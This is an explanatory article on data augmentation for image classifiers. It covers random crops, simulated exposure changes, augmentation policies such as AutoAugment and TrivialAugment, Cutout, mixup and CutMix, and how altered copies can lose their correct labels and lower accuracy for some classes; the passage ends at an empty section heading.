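# Data augmentation for robust neural networks: what altered training images teach, and how the method compares with adversarial training

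## Background: learning from examples and failing on altered ones

Data augmentation means training a neural network on altered copies of its training examples. To teach a network to recognise horses, an engineer might crop a photograph of a horse at random or brighten it, then add the result to the training set with the same label, "horse". Engineers used the method on road scenes and handwritten characters in the 1990s, and it is now standard in training image networks. It usually improves accuracy on new photographs, and some versions also help when the input is noisy, blurred or poorly lit.

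Adversarial training also uses altered copies, but it chooses the alterations by search instead of at random. For each example, the search finds an alteration, within a set limit, that makes the current network fail, and the network then trains on that altered copy. The search takes much more computation than random cropping, so it is important to know how much of the same protection random cropping can give.

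### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue), and returns a probability for each possible label. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote their network's output as p(label | an input image). A neural network computes these probabilities in layers, multiplying numbers by its weights and adding the results. A small network has tens of thousands of weights and a large one has billions.

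The weights start out random, and so do the answers. Training needs a set of n labelled images, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a loss ℓ, which measures how far the network's output f(x; w) under the weights w lies from the correct label y. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the horse photograph comes out as "horse" with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at probability 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training tries to make the average over all the examples small:

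L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which LeCun, Bottou and colleagues applied to reading handwriting in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The program moves the weights a short step against the gradient, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the length of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice it estimates the gradient from one image or a small batch. The estimate is noisy, but it takes much less computation, and on large sets with many similar examples training reaches a good solution sooner.

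The image-label pairs in the formula for L can come from any source, so augmentation can include altered copies of training images. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) write a derived sample, meaning an altered copy with its label, as (T(x), y), where T is a transformation drawn at random.

Most experiments on augmentation use one of two network designs. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so when a horse in the image moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response moves ten pixels with it. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them at every layer, in proportions that it computes from the image. Its design builds in fewer assumptions about shifts and neighbouring pixels, so it has to learn more about them from the data.

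### The datasets

Researchers try most ideas first on CIFAR-10, a small dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 for each of ten classes, including airplane, frog, horse and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers.

ImageNet is far larger. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in the full collection. Researchers who report training "on ImageNet" usually mean the selection used for its yearly competition, which in 2012 had 1,000 classes and 1,431,167 images.

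CINIC-10 fills some of the space between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) took all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and added 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They split the 270,000 images into equal sets for training, validation (tuning choices during development) and testing. The added pictures are rougher than the originals. The object is not always in the centre, and some pictures labelled as deer show cows or goats.

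### Overfitting

Training lowers a network's loss on the training images in order to lower its error rate on images it has not trained on, which is estimated with a test set. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to others. The sign of overfitting is test accuracy well below training accuracy.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can reach perfect training accuracy without learning anything useful. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. A larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels on ImageNet.

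With the true labels, the same CIFAR-10 network again reached 100% accuracy in training, but it also reached 85.75% on the test images. Training on random crops raised test accuracy to 89.31% and left training accuracy at 100%. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps the weights small, added only 0.3 points to test accuracy when Zhang and colleagues used it alone. They concluded that techniques such as augmentation often help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good test accuracy. Their evidence that these techniques aren't necessary is that the network reached 85.75%, most of its test accuracy, without them.

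An older rule of thumb relates the gap to the amount of data. According to LeCun and colleagues, theory and experiment put the difference between test and training error at roughly

k · (h/n)^α

where n is the number of training examples, h the capacity of the network (loosely, how many different labellings it could fit), k a constant and α a number between 0.5 and 1. At α = 1, twice the data halves the gap; at α = 0.5 that takes four times the data. The random labels are awkward for the part of the rule that concerns capacity. A single network, with a single capacity, had a gap of 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones, so h cannot be what sets the gap. The part about n has held up better, at least in direction, and it is the simplest argument for augmentation: more examples narrow the gap, and altered copies are the cheapest examples to be had.

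### Variation, corruption and attack

Test images normally come from the same source as the training images, but the images a network receives in use often do not. Any difference between the training images and those in use is called a distribution shift. Three kinds of change to an input need to be considered separately, because a network can perform well on one and badly on another.

Ordinary variation occurs when the photographer of the horse steps to the left, comes back an hour later or uses a different camera. Nothing is wrong with the new picture, but such small differences can matter. Darlow and colleagues found that the colour values in CIFAR-10 and in the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 have nearly the same distribution. However, the makers of the two collections processed their pictures differently, and Geiping and colleagues treat the move from CINIC-10 to CIFAR-10 as a mild distribution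 shift.

A corruption is damage to an image that nobody chose with the network in mind, such as fog, camera shake or sensor noise in low light. A standard test for this is CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with common corruptions added. Geiping and colleagues trained networks on CINIC-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-10, which differs mildly from the training data, strong augmentation soon matched training on many more real images. On CIFAR-10-C, it did better than even a much larger collection of undamaged images would have done.

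An attacker computes a change to a specific photograph to make a specific network misclassify it. The calculation typically uses the same kind of gradient as training, but taken with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A photograph of a horse altered this way may look unchanged to a person, while the network classifies it as a truck.

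The borders between ordinary variation, corruption and attack are not sharp. Underexposure changes from ordinary variation to corruption as it becomes more severe. Random noise and an adversarial attack can change every pixel by the same amount and differ only in how they were produced.

Each kind of change needs its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. To measure accuracy under corruption, the tester applies fog, blur or noise to every test image, at one or more strengths, and takes the share of all the altered images that the network labels correctly. The horse in light fog and the horse in thick fog count as separate images, so a network that labels only one of them correctly scores 50% on the pair.

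Attacks need a limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a horse with one of a truck. This limit is called the perturbation budget. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. A pixel whose red value is 120 can then take any value from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the range. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker adds a pattern δ to the image x, with |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255 for every value j.

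Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image of a horse can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the budget, so the number of permitted versions has about 3,780 digits. Testers can't try them all, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

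### From distorted digits to AlexNet

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes an early use of altered copies. Pomerleau trained a network to steer a modified van from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels, with a human driver's steering as the label. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. Pomerleau's program therefore made 14 more images from each one by shifting and rotating it, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. It also calculated a new steering direction for each image, because a van that is too far left has to steer right. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour. In image classification, an altered copy usually keeps the original label,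 but that label can be wrong. For example, a tight crop of the horse photograph may contain only grass.

For the rest of the decade, researchers tested augmentation mainly on handwriting. *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition* (Yaeger, Lyon and Webb, 1996) described the system that read hand-printed English on Apple's Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer. Yaeger and colleagues made small random changes to the slant, rotation and scale of the pen strokes. They chose the amounts by experiment and inspected samples to check that the altered letters stayed within the natural range of handwriting. Earlier work on speech had added a fixed number of transformed copies to the training set. Yaeger and colleagues instead drew new distortions throughout training, as most augmentation does today.

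LeCun and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their convolutional network, LeNet-5, misclassified 0.95% of the test digits. When they added 540,000 randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and slanted copies to the training set, the error fell to 0.8%, or about 15 fewer mistakes. They put the uncertainty of such figures at about 0.1 points, so the gain is probably real but small. Networks with one hidden layer and no convolution gained more in absolute terms, with the error of one falling from 4.7% to 3.6%. This would make sense if networks learn from the copies to tolerate shifts, which convolutional networks partly do by design.

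The choice of distortion also mattered. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, imitated the small tremors of a writing hand. Their program gave every pixel a random displacement, smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and scaled them to the strength that worked best. A simple two-layer network misread 1.6% of the MNIST test digits when trained without distortions, 1.1% with shifts, rotations and slants, and 0.7% with these elastic distortions. A convolutional network's error fell from 0.6% with the simpler distortions to 0.4% with the elastic ones, the best result on MNIST that Simard and colleagues knew of. They explained that distorting a digit is easy, while writing a program to undo an unknown distortion can be very hard. Training on distorted digits leaves the hard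 part to the network and adds no computation to recognition.

Researchers then applied augmentation to colour photographs. Krizhevsky reported that an early convolutional network had a test error on CIFAR-10 of 18% without augmentation and 11% with it. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network now called AlexNet on ImageNet, using random crops of each photograph and mirror images of the crops. This made the training set 2,048 times larger.

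Those copies depend heavily on one another. Two crops that lie a pixel apart are almost the same picture, and all 2,048 versions of the horse show the same animal in the same field on the same afternoon. The rule for the gap between training and test error assumes independent examples, and the MNIST figures roughly indicate how much less dependent ones help. By the rule, ten times as many independent digits should have cut LeNet-5's gap to a third or less, but a training set ten times as large, nine-tenths of it distorted copies, cut the test error by about a sixth. The comparison is rough because the gap is only part of the test error, and because LeCun and colleagues kept the length of training the same, so each image in the enlarged set came up only twice.

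## How a crop or an exposure change makes a new training sample

Augmentation changes what the training loss averages over. Ordinary training averages the loss over n photographs. Augmented training also averages over the alterations that an augmentation policy can make to each photograph:

L_aug(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ E_T[ℓ(f(T(xᵢ); w), yᵢ)]

Here T is a random alteration, and E_T is the average over all alterations, each weighted by how often the policy draws it. If the policy mirrors a photograph half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the horse photograph contributes half its own loss plus half the loss of its mirror image.

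### Fresh copies and stored copies

Random crops allow too many alterations for a program to compute this average exactly, so the program estimates it during training. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) describes how the program draws a new alteration for each photograph in a batch and computes the gradient on the altered copies. The average of this gradient over all possible draws equals the gradient of L_aug, so the program can minimise the full average without storing an enlarged dataset.

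DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, use the standard recipe for CIFAR-10. They add four blank pixels to every side of the photograph, cut a random 32 by 32 square out of the resulting 40 by 40 image, and mirror it half the time. The square can lie in 9 × 9 positions, mirrored or not, so each photograph has 162 versions. Over 200 passes through the data, the network trains on about 115 of them, some more than once.

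The alternative is to make a fixed number of copies before training and reuse them in every pass, as LeCun and colleagues did with their distorted digits. Geiping and colleagues tested stored copies made with TrivialAugment, a policy that makes strong random alterations. Replacing every training photograph with a single stored copy lowered accuracy on test images from the same source. Using two or four stored copies of each photograph raised accuracy well above that of ordinary training and gave most of the benefit of fresh copies. Fresh copies add little training time, however, because the main processor can alter the next batch while the graphics chip trains on the current one.

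Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, analyse the same choice mathematically. They count how many alterations a program has to draw before the gradient of L_aug has length at most ε, so that training has nearly levelled off. If the program draws new alterations at every step, the number grows as 1/ε⁴. If it draws one sample at the start and reuses it, the number grows as log|G|/ε², where |G| is the number of possible alterations. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is 100 million and 1/ε² is 10,000.

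The saving matters when valid alterations are hard to find, such as when scientists must first discover the symmetries of their data. It matters little for photographs, because making a crop takes almost no work. The proof also doesn't cover crops, because it requires that every alteration have another that undoes it, and a crop permanently discards pixels.

A program can also put several altered versions of a photograph into one batch. A batch of 1,024 images could hold 1,024 photographs once each, or 256 photographs in four versions each. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, found that using several versions per photograph gave higher test accuracy, even with the same number of steps and the same total computation. This is surprising because each batch then contains fewer different photographs.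 Their experiments suggest that random alterations add a harmful kind of noise to the gradient, and that using several versions of each photograph partly averages it out.

### Random resized crop

Random resized crop is by far the most widely used augmentation, according to Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. For a photograph W pixels wide and H pixels high, it has four steps, which Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos set out in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021):

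1. Draw an area share s between 0.08 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Draw an aspect ratio r, the width divided by the height, between 3/4 and 4/3. The draw is uniform in the logarithm of r, so wide and tall shapes are equally common.
3. Cut out a rectangle √(sHWr) pixels wide and √(sHW/r) pixels high, at a random position inside the photograph.
4. Resize the rectangle to 224 × 224 pixels.

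The two sides multiply to sHW, the chosen share of the area, and the width divided by the height gives r.

Suppose the horse photograph is 500 pixels wide and 400 high, so that HW is 200,000, and the program draws s = 0.25 and r = 4/3. The rectangle is then √(0.25 × 200,000 × 4/3) ≈ 258 pixels wide and √(0.25 × 200,000 × 3/4) ≈ 194 pixels high, and it can be placed at about 50,000 positions in the photograph. Resizing it to a square multiplies the width by 0.87 and the height by 1.16, so a head of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 87 wide and 116 high. Together, the crop and resize change the horse's position in the frame and its size, and make it thinner.

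Some draws produce a crop that does not fit inside the photograph. With s = 1 and r = 1, the crop would be a square with sides of 447 pixels, but the photograph is only 400 pixels high. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, discards such a draw and tries again.

### Why objects look larger in training than in testing

Test images normally get no random alterations, so that the score does not depend on luck. The usual preparation resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224 square. The resizing shrinks the 500 × 400 photograph to 320 × 256, and an object 100 pixels across to 64 pixels. In training, a crop with s = 0.08 and r = 1 has sides of about 126 pixels. Enlarging it to 224 × 224 makes the same object about 178 pixels across, nearly three times its size in the test.

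Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out this mismatch in general. For a square photograph and a square crop,

(size in the test) / (size in training) = √s · 256/224

The ratio of an object's apparent size in the test to its apparent size in training ranges from 0.32 for the tightest crops to 1.14 for a crop of the whole photograph. Touvron and colleagues put the average at about 0.80, so an object typically looks about a quarter larger in training than in the test. It looks larger in about three quarters of the crops. This matters because a convolutional network has a built-in way of handling a shift in an object's position but not a change in its size, so it must learn to recognise each size from examples.

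Touvron and colleagues' remedy is to enlarge the test images. They trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on 224-pixel crops from ImageNet. It labelled 77.0% of the test images correctly at 224 pixels, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Before its final layer, the network averages the responses from all positions in the image, a grid of 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel image and 14 × 14 for a 448-pixel one. Averages over the larger grid are less spread out than those the final layer learned from, which is partly why accuracy falls again at large sizes. The researchers therefore briefly retrained the end of the network on images prepared as in the test, which raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels.

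Engineers can also keep the test size and shrink the training crops, which saves computation. ResNet-50 reached 77.1% accuracy when trained on 128-pixel crops, given the same brief retraining and tested at 224 pixels. The whole procedure took 124 hours on one graphics chip, compared with 134 hours for ordinary training at 224 pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used a later recipe of this kind, training at 176 pixels and testing at 224.

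Drawing fewer tight crops would also reduce the mismatch, but it would make the training images less varied. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested this trade-off on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a smaller network. They kept the range of s and changed how often each value came up. With the standard uniform draw, where s averages 0.54, accuracy was 70.1%. Raising the average to 0.69 made no real difference, and raising it to 0.92 reduced accuracy to 69.3%. Lowering the average to 0.16 reduced accuracy much more, to 63.7%, barely above the 63.5% that the network reached without augmentation.

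### Simulating a change of exposure

Exposure is the amount of light that a camera collects for a picture. Photographers count it in stops, and one stop more means twice the light. A training program has only the finished image file, so it imitates a change of exposure by multiplying every pixel value by a brightness factor b. This factor differs from the ratio of light, because image files do not store light in proportion. To a good approximation they follow a gamma curve,

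v = q^(1/2.2)

where q is the amount of light and v the stored value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the light gives (2q)^(1/2.2) = 2^(1/2.2) · v ≈ 1.37v. A stored value of 120 out of 255 becomes 164. Any value above 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, or 186 out of 255, would pass the maximum, so the program clips it to 255. Two parts of a cloud with values of 200 and 240 both end up at 255, and the difference between them is lost.

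In general, a brightness factor b corresponds to 2.2 · log₂(b) stops. In their ImageNet experiments, Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, used a brightness setting of 0.4, which means a random factor from 0.6 to 1.4. Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Augmentation*, a textbook chapter, uses 0.5 to 1.5. Some automatic policies go much further:

| Where the range comes from | Brightness factor | Change in stops |
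|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hutter, ImageNet colour changes | 0.6 to 1.4 | −1.6 to +1.1 |
| Dive into Deep Learning | 0.5 to 1.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| RandAugment policy | 0.1 to 1.9 | −7.3 to +2.0 |
| TrivialAugment policy, wide version | 0.01 to 2 | −14.6 to +2.2 |

All these ranges allow more darkening than brightening. At a factor of 0.01, no pixel value exceeds 3 out of 255, and the horse is practically invisible. To allow equal changes in exposure in both directions, an engineer can draw the number of stops E uniformly from a range symmetric around zero and set b = 2^(E/2.2). For 1.5 stops either way, b runs from about 0.62 to 1.60.

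A real camera would record a different picture at the new exposure, because light reaches the sensor as separate photons whose number varies at random. If a pixel collects 1,000 photons on average, the count varies by about √1,000 ≈ 32, or 3%. With four stops less light, the pixel collects about 63 photons and the count varies by about 8, or 13%, which shows up as grain. Multiplying the pixel values of a well-lit photograph scales the noise along with the picture, so the noise stays at 3% and the simulated night scene has less grain than a real one.

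The program also cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record. If the sky in the original is pure white, darkening the file by one stop turns it an even grey with a pixel value of 186, whereas a shorter exposure in the camera might have captured the clouds. Cameras also adjust contrast and colour, remove noise, sharpen and compress before they save a picture, and how they do this can depend on the exposure. The way the photographer changes the exposure matters too, because a longer shutter time blurs a galloping horse and a wider aperture blurs the background. Some researchers therefore also test networks on photographs taken at different real camera settings.

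### Policies: which alterations, how often and how strongly

Engineers long chose their alterations by hand. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a search program instead. The program chose from 16 operations, including rotation, shearing (slanting the image), brightness, contrast and colour inversion, and combined them into policies. Each policy consists of five pairs of operations, and each operation has a probability and a strength. One pair, for photographs of house numbers, shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. During training, each image gets one of the five pairs, picked at random. With 11 possible probabilities and 10 possible strengths for each operation, there are about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies.

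A separate neural network proposed the policies. For CIFAR-10, the system tested each proposal by training a small image classifier on 4,000 photographs and measuring its accuracy on others. Reinforcement learning then used that accuracy as a reward, adjusting the first network to make good proposals more likely. After about 15,000 proposals, Cubuk and colleagues merged the best five policies into one. The search took 5,000 hours of graphics-chip time for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the resulting policy raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%.

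The search seemed worth the computation. On CIFAR-10, one network had a test error of 3.9% with crops and mirroring, 3.1% with Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) and 2.6% with AutoAugment. Random policies built from the same operations averaged 3.1%, no better than Cutout alone. But within three years, much simpler random rules matched AutoAugment's results.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the policy to two numbers, N and M. For each image, the program picks N operations from a list of 14, all equally likely, and applies them all at the same strength, M. Trying a few values of N and M was enough to match AutoAugment's 77.6% on ImageNet. The experiments also showed a weakness in AutoAugment's shortcut of searching with a small network and few photographs, because the best strength increased with the size of the network and the number of training images.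 The effect of the number of images is unexpected, since a small training set is easier to overfit and might seem to need stronger alterations. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong alterations obscure the little information a small set contains.

TrivialAugment has no settings to search for. The program draws one operation and one strength for each image, both uniformly at random. Müller and Hutter compared the policies on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, using the same network and their own code for all of them:

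| Policy | Operations per image | Search cost, in training runs | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation only | – | none | 82.2% |
| AutoAugment | up to 2 | 40 to 800 | 82.9% |
| RandAugment | 1 to 3 | 4 to 80 | 83.1% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | none | 84.3% |

Most of TrivialAugment's lead comes from its wider range of strengths, which allows rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30. With RandAugment's ranges it scored 83.5%. On ImageNet it reached 78.1%, against 77.6% for each of the other two policies, but their figures came from other training setups. Müller and Hutter's network already scored 77.2% with standard augmentation, against 76.3% in the AutoAugment experiments, so the policy may not explain the half-point lead. The comparison does show that image classification doesn't require a computationally heavy search for a policy. TrivialAugment still needed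 tuning for locating objects within an image. All three policies are meant mainly to improve clean accuracy, whereas AugMix blends several altered versions of an image to protect against corruptions.

### Cutout, mixup and CutMix

Cutout blanks out a square at a random place in each training image and, like a crop or a brightness change, keeps the label the same. For CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor used a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. Letting the square extend past the image's edge proved important, probably because the network then also trains on some images that are nearly complete. Added to crops and mirroring, Cutout lowered the test error of ResNet-18 from 4.7% to 4.0%. In an earlier version, DeVries and Taylor covered the parts of the image to which the network responded most strongly, but they dropped this targeting because random squares worked just as well.

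Cutout can also make a network less accurate. In the AutoAugment experiments, masking a 20 by 20 pixel square raised the error on house numbers from 13.2% to 32.5% when the training set had only 1,000 images. A square of that size can cover most of a digit. With the full training set of about 600,000 images, the same square reduced the error slightly.

Mixup changes the label together with the image. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two training examples in the same proportion:

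x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When a horse image is blended with a truck image at λ = 0.7, the truck shows faintly through the horse, and the label is 0.7 horse and 0.3 truck. The loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities. The setting α controls how λ is distributed. At α = 1 all values of λ are equally likely, while a small α gives mostly values near 0 or 1, so one image dominates. Mixup cut ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. On ImageNet it lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.2 points after 90 passes over the data and by 1.5 points after 200. Blending only images of the same class did not produce these gains.

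Changing the labels also changes the solution that training finds. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this with a model that has a single input x, either −1 or 1. The correct label is "positive" in a quarter of the cases at −1 and in three quarters at 1. The model gives the probability of "positive" as 1/(1 + e^−(b+wx)), and ordinary training finds b = 0 and w = log 3, which reproduces both frequencies exactly. Mixup adds inputs between −1 and 1, whose average labels lie on a straight line from 1/4 to 3/4. The model's curve is not straight, so it fits these inputs better with a smaller w. Its predictions at −1 and 1 then move towards 1/2 and no longer match the true frequencies.

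*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) cuts a rectangle out of a training image, as Cutout does, but fills it with the same region of another training image. Each image's share of the label equals its share of the area. If the original image has width W and height H and keeps a share λ of the area, the rectangle measures W√(1 − λ) by H√(1 − λ). At λ = 0.75 in a 224-pixel image, a 112 by 112 patch of the truck photograph covers part of the horse, and the label is 0.75 horse and 0.25 truck.

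Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 passes with each method. The error was 23.7% with standard augmentation, 22.9% with Cutout, 22.6% with mixup and 21.4% with CutMix. They took the best result from each training run, which makes all the figures slightly too favourable but should not affect the ranking much. CutMix's labels are approximate because they are based on area, which is a rough guide to content. A patch from the edge of the truck photograph may contain only road, but the label is still one quarter truck.

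## When an altered image keeps its label

Apart from mixup and CutMix, the alterations described so far keep the original label, which is right only if they are label-preserving, meaning that the label is still correct afterwards. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, put this as a condition. If f*(x) is the correct label of an image x, an alteration T is label-preserving for that image when

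f*(T(x)) = f*(x)

They proved that if some copies break this condition, a network that fits every copy's given label cannot match f* everywhere. For example, a network that labels a crop of plain grass "horse" is wrong about that crop, no matter how well it fits the training set.

### Letters, flowers, scans and wheels

The same alteration can be harmless for one label and wrong for another. Mirroring turns a lower-case b into a d but leaves a capital A unchanged. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it is a 9. TrivialAugment's widest rotation is 135 degrees, which leaves a 6 only 45 degrees away from an upright 9.

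Whether an altered image keeps its label depends on the set of labels as well as the image. If a program shifts the colour of a dandelion from yellow to blue, the label is still correct when the network only has to tell flowers from trees. If the network has to name the species, "dandelion" is a doubtful label, because the copy looks rather like chicory, a blue flower of similar shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried mild random colour changes on ImageNet, average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, but a significant number of classes lost accuracy, often because the network confused them with a class that differs in colour or texture.

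Brightness in a medical scan can indicate disease. A CT scan measures how strongly each point of the body absorbs X-rays, and a fatty liver looks darker than a healthy one. Darkening the scan of a healthy liver can therefore make the liver look fatty while the image keeps the label "healthy".

Cropping can remove the finding from an image. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) gives the example of a scan with a B-line, a bright streak that can be a sign of fluid in the lung. One random crop contains the streak and another does not, but training treats them as two views of the same thing. Even so, random cropping was the most useful of the standard alterations for both tasks that involved finding an object in the scan. An alteration that spoils some copies may still help training overall.

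A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel. Whether the label "car" is wrong for that crop depends on whether the dataset also has a label for wheels. ImageNet has classes for both "minivan" and "car wheel", and many of its photographs contain objects from several classes even before cropping. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found more than one valid label for 33.3% of them. One photograph originally labelled "balloon" also contains a minivan and a car wheel. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect.

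### How often a crop misses the object

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, drew 100 standard random crops from each validation image and compared them with the box that marks the labelled object. Of these crops, 8% missed the box entirely. For only 23.5% was the area shared by crop and box more than half of the area they covered together. This second figure makes cropping look worse than it is, because a large crop that contains all of a small object also falls below that threshold.

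They then gave each crop its own label. A strong classifier, trained on much more data, produced a 15 × 15 grid of label scores for every training photograph, and the training program averaged the scores inside each crop. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. Most of the gain remained when the labels allowed several classes but ignored the crop's position (78.5%), or when they followed the position but allowed only one class (78.4%). A single label from the same classifier for the whole photograph gave no gain. So bad crop labels seem to lower the standard recipe's accuracy by about a point, much less than the 6.6 points that random resized crop added to ResNet-18 in Bouchacourt and colleagues' experiments.

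A simpler correction lowers the label's confidence as the alteration gets stronger, for example from 100% "horse" to 80%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this helps only when one kind of alteration dominates the policy, which is rare in modern training.

Extreme cropping can remove most of what distinguishes one class from another. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) studies networks that train without labels, and links CIFAR-10 images whose crops look similar. At a suitable crop strength, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class, and a simple classifier using the network's outputs reached 75% accuracy. When the cropping was too strong, accuracy was 29% and 87.6% of the links joined different classes, close to the figure of about 90% expected from linking images from ten equal classes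 at random.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different limits on the smallest crop, from 100% of the photograph down to the usual 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks per setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The effect carried over to iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with 10,000 classes, when the researchers kept the ImageNet networks fixed and trained only a final layer on the new photographs. Accuracy on one of these classes was 70% when the ImageNet training had not used random crops and 30% when it had.

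Their explanation is that some classes can be cropped more heavily than others before the label stops being valid. They ran six ready-made networks on cropped photographs. On average, accuracy held up until the crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to drop at around 50%. Applying the same cropping policy to every class therefore produces many validly labeled copies of some classes and few of others, even if the dataset began with equal numbers of each.

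The number of classes that cropping appears to harm depends on the test used. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared five ResNet-18 networks trained with random resized crop and five trained without it. On average, 12.3% of the classes had lower accuracy with cropping, some by as much as 22 points. This figure includes any fall, however small. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points, and some of the falls must be due to chance. Balestriero and colleagues used a stricter statistical test. At 99% confidence, they could rule out a benefit from cropping for 2.6% of the classes with ResNet-50, for 0.7% with a vision transformer and for none with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

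The same test complicates their explanation. With ResNet-50, they could rule out a benefit from weight decay for 15.3% of the classes. Weight decay doesn't alter the images, so mismatched labels can't be the reason. Any technique that restrains a network may suit some classes better than others, and cropping probably does harm both by restraining the network and by producing images that no longer match their labels.

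Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found the same pattern outside ImageNet, on three smaller datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Accuracy on "sandal" peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36% of each side. Accuracy on "coat" began to fall from 86% when they removed 10%, and was near zero at 43%. But all crops at a given strength were the same size, and the test pictures were whole. At 43%, every object looked 1.75 times larger in training than in the test, so part of the fall probably comes from this change in size and not from crops that no longer fit their labels. A vision transformer was again more robust.

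### How much of the harm is in the test labels

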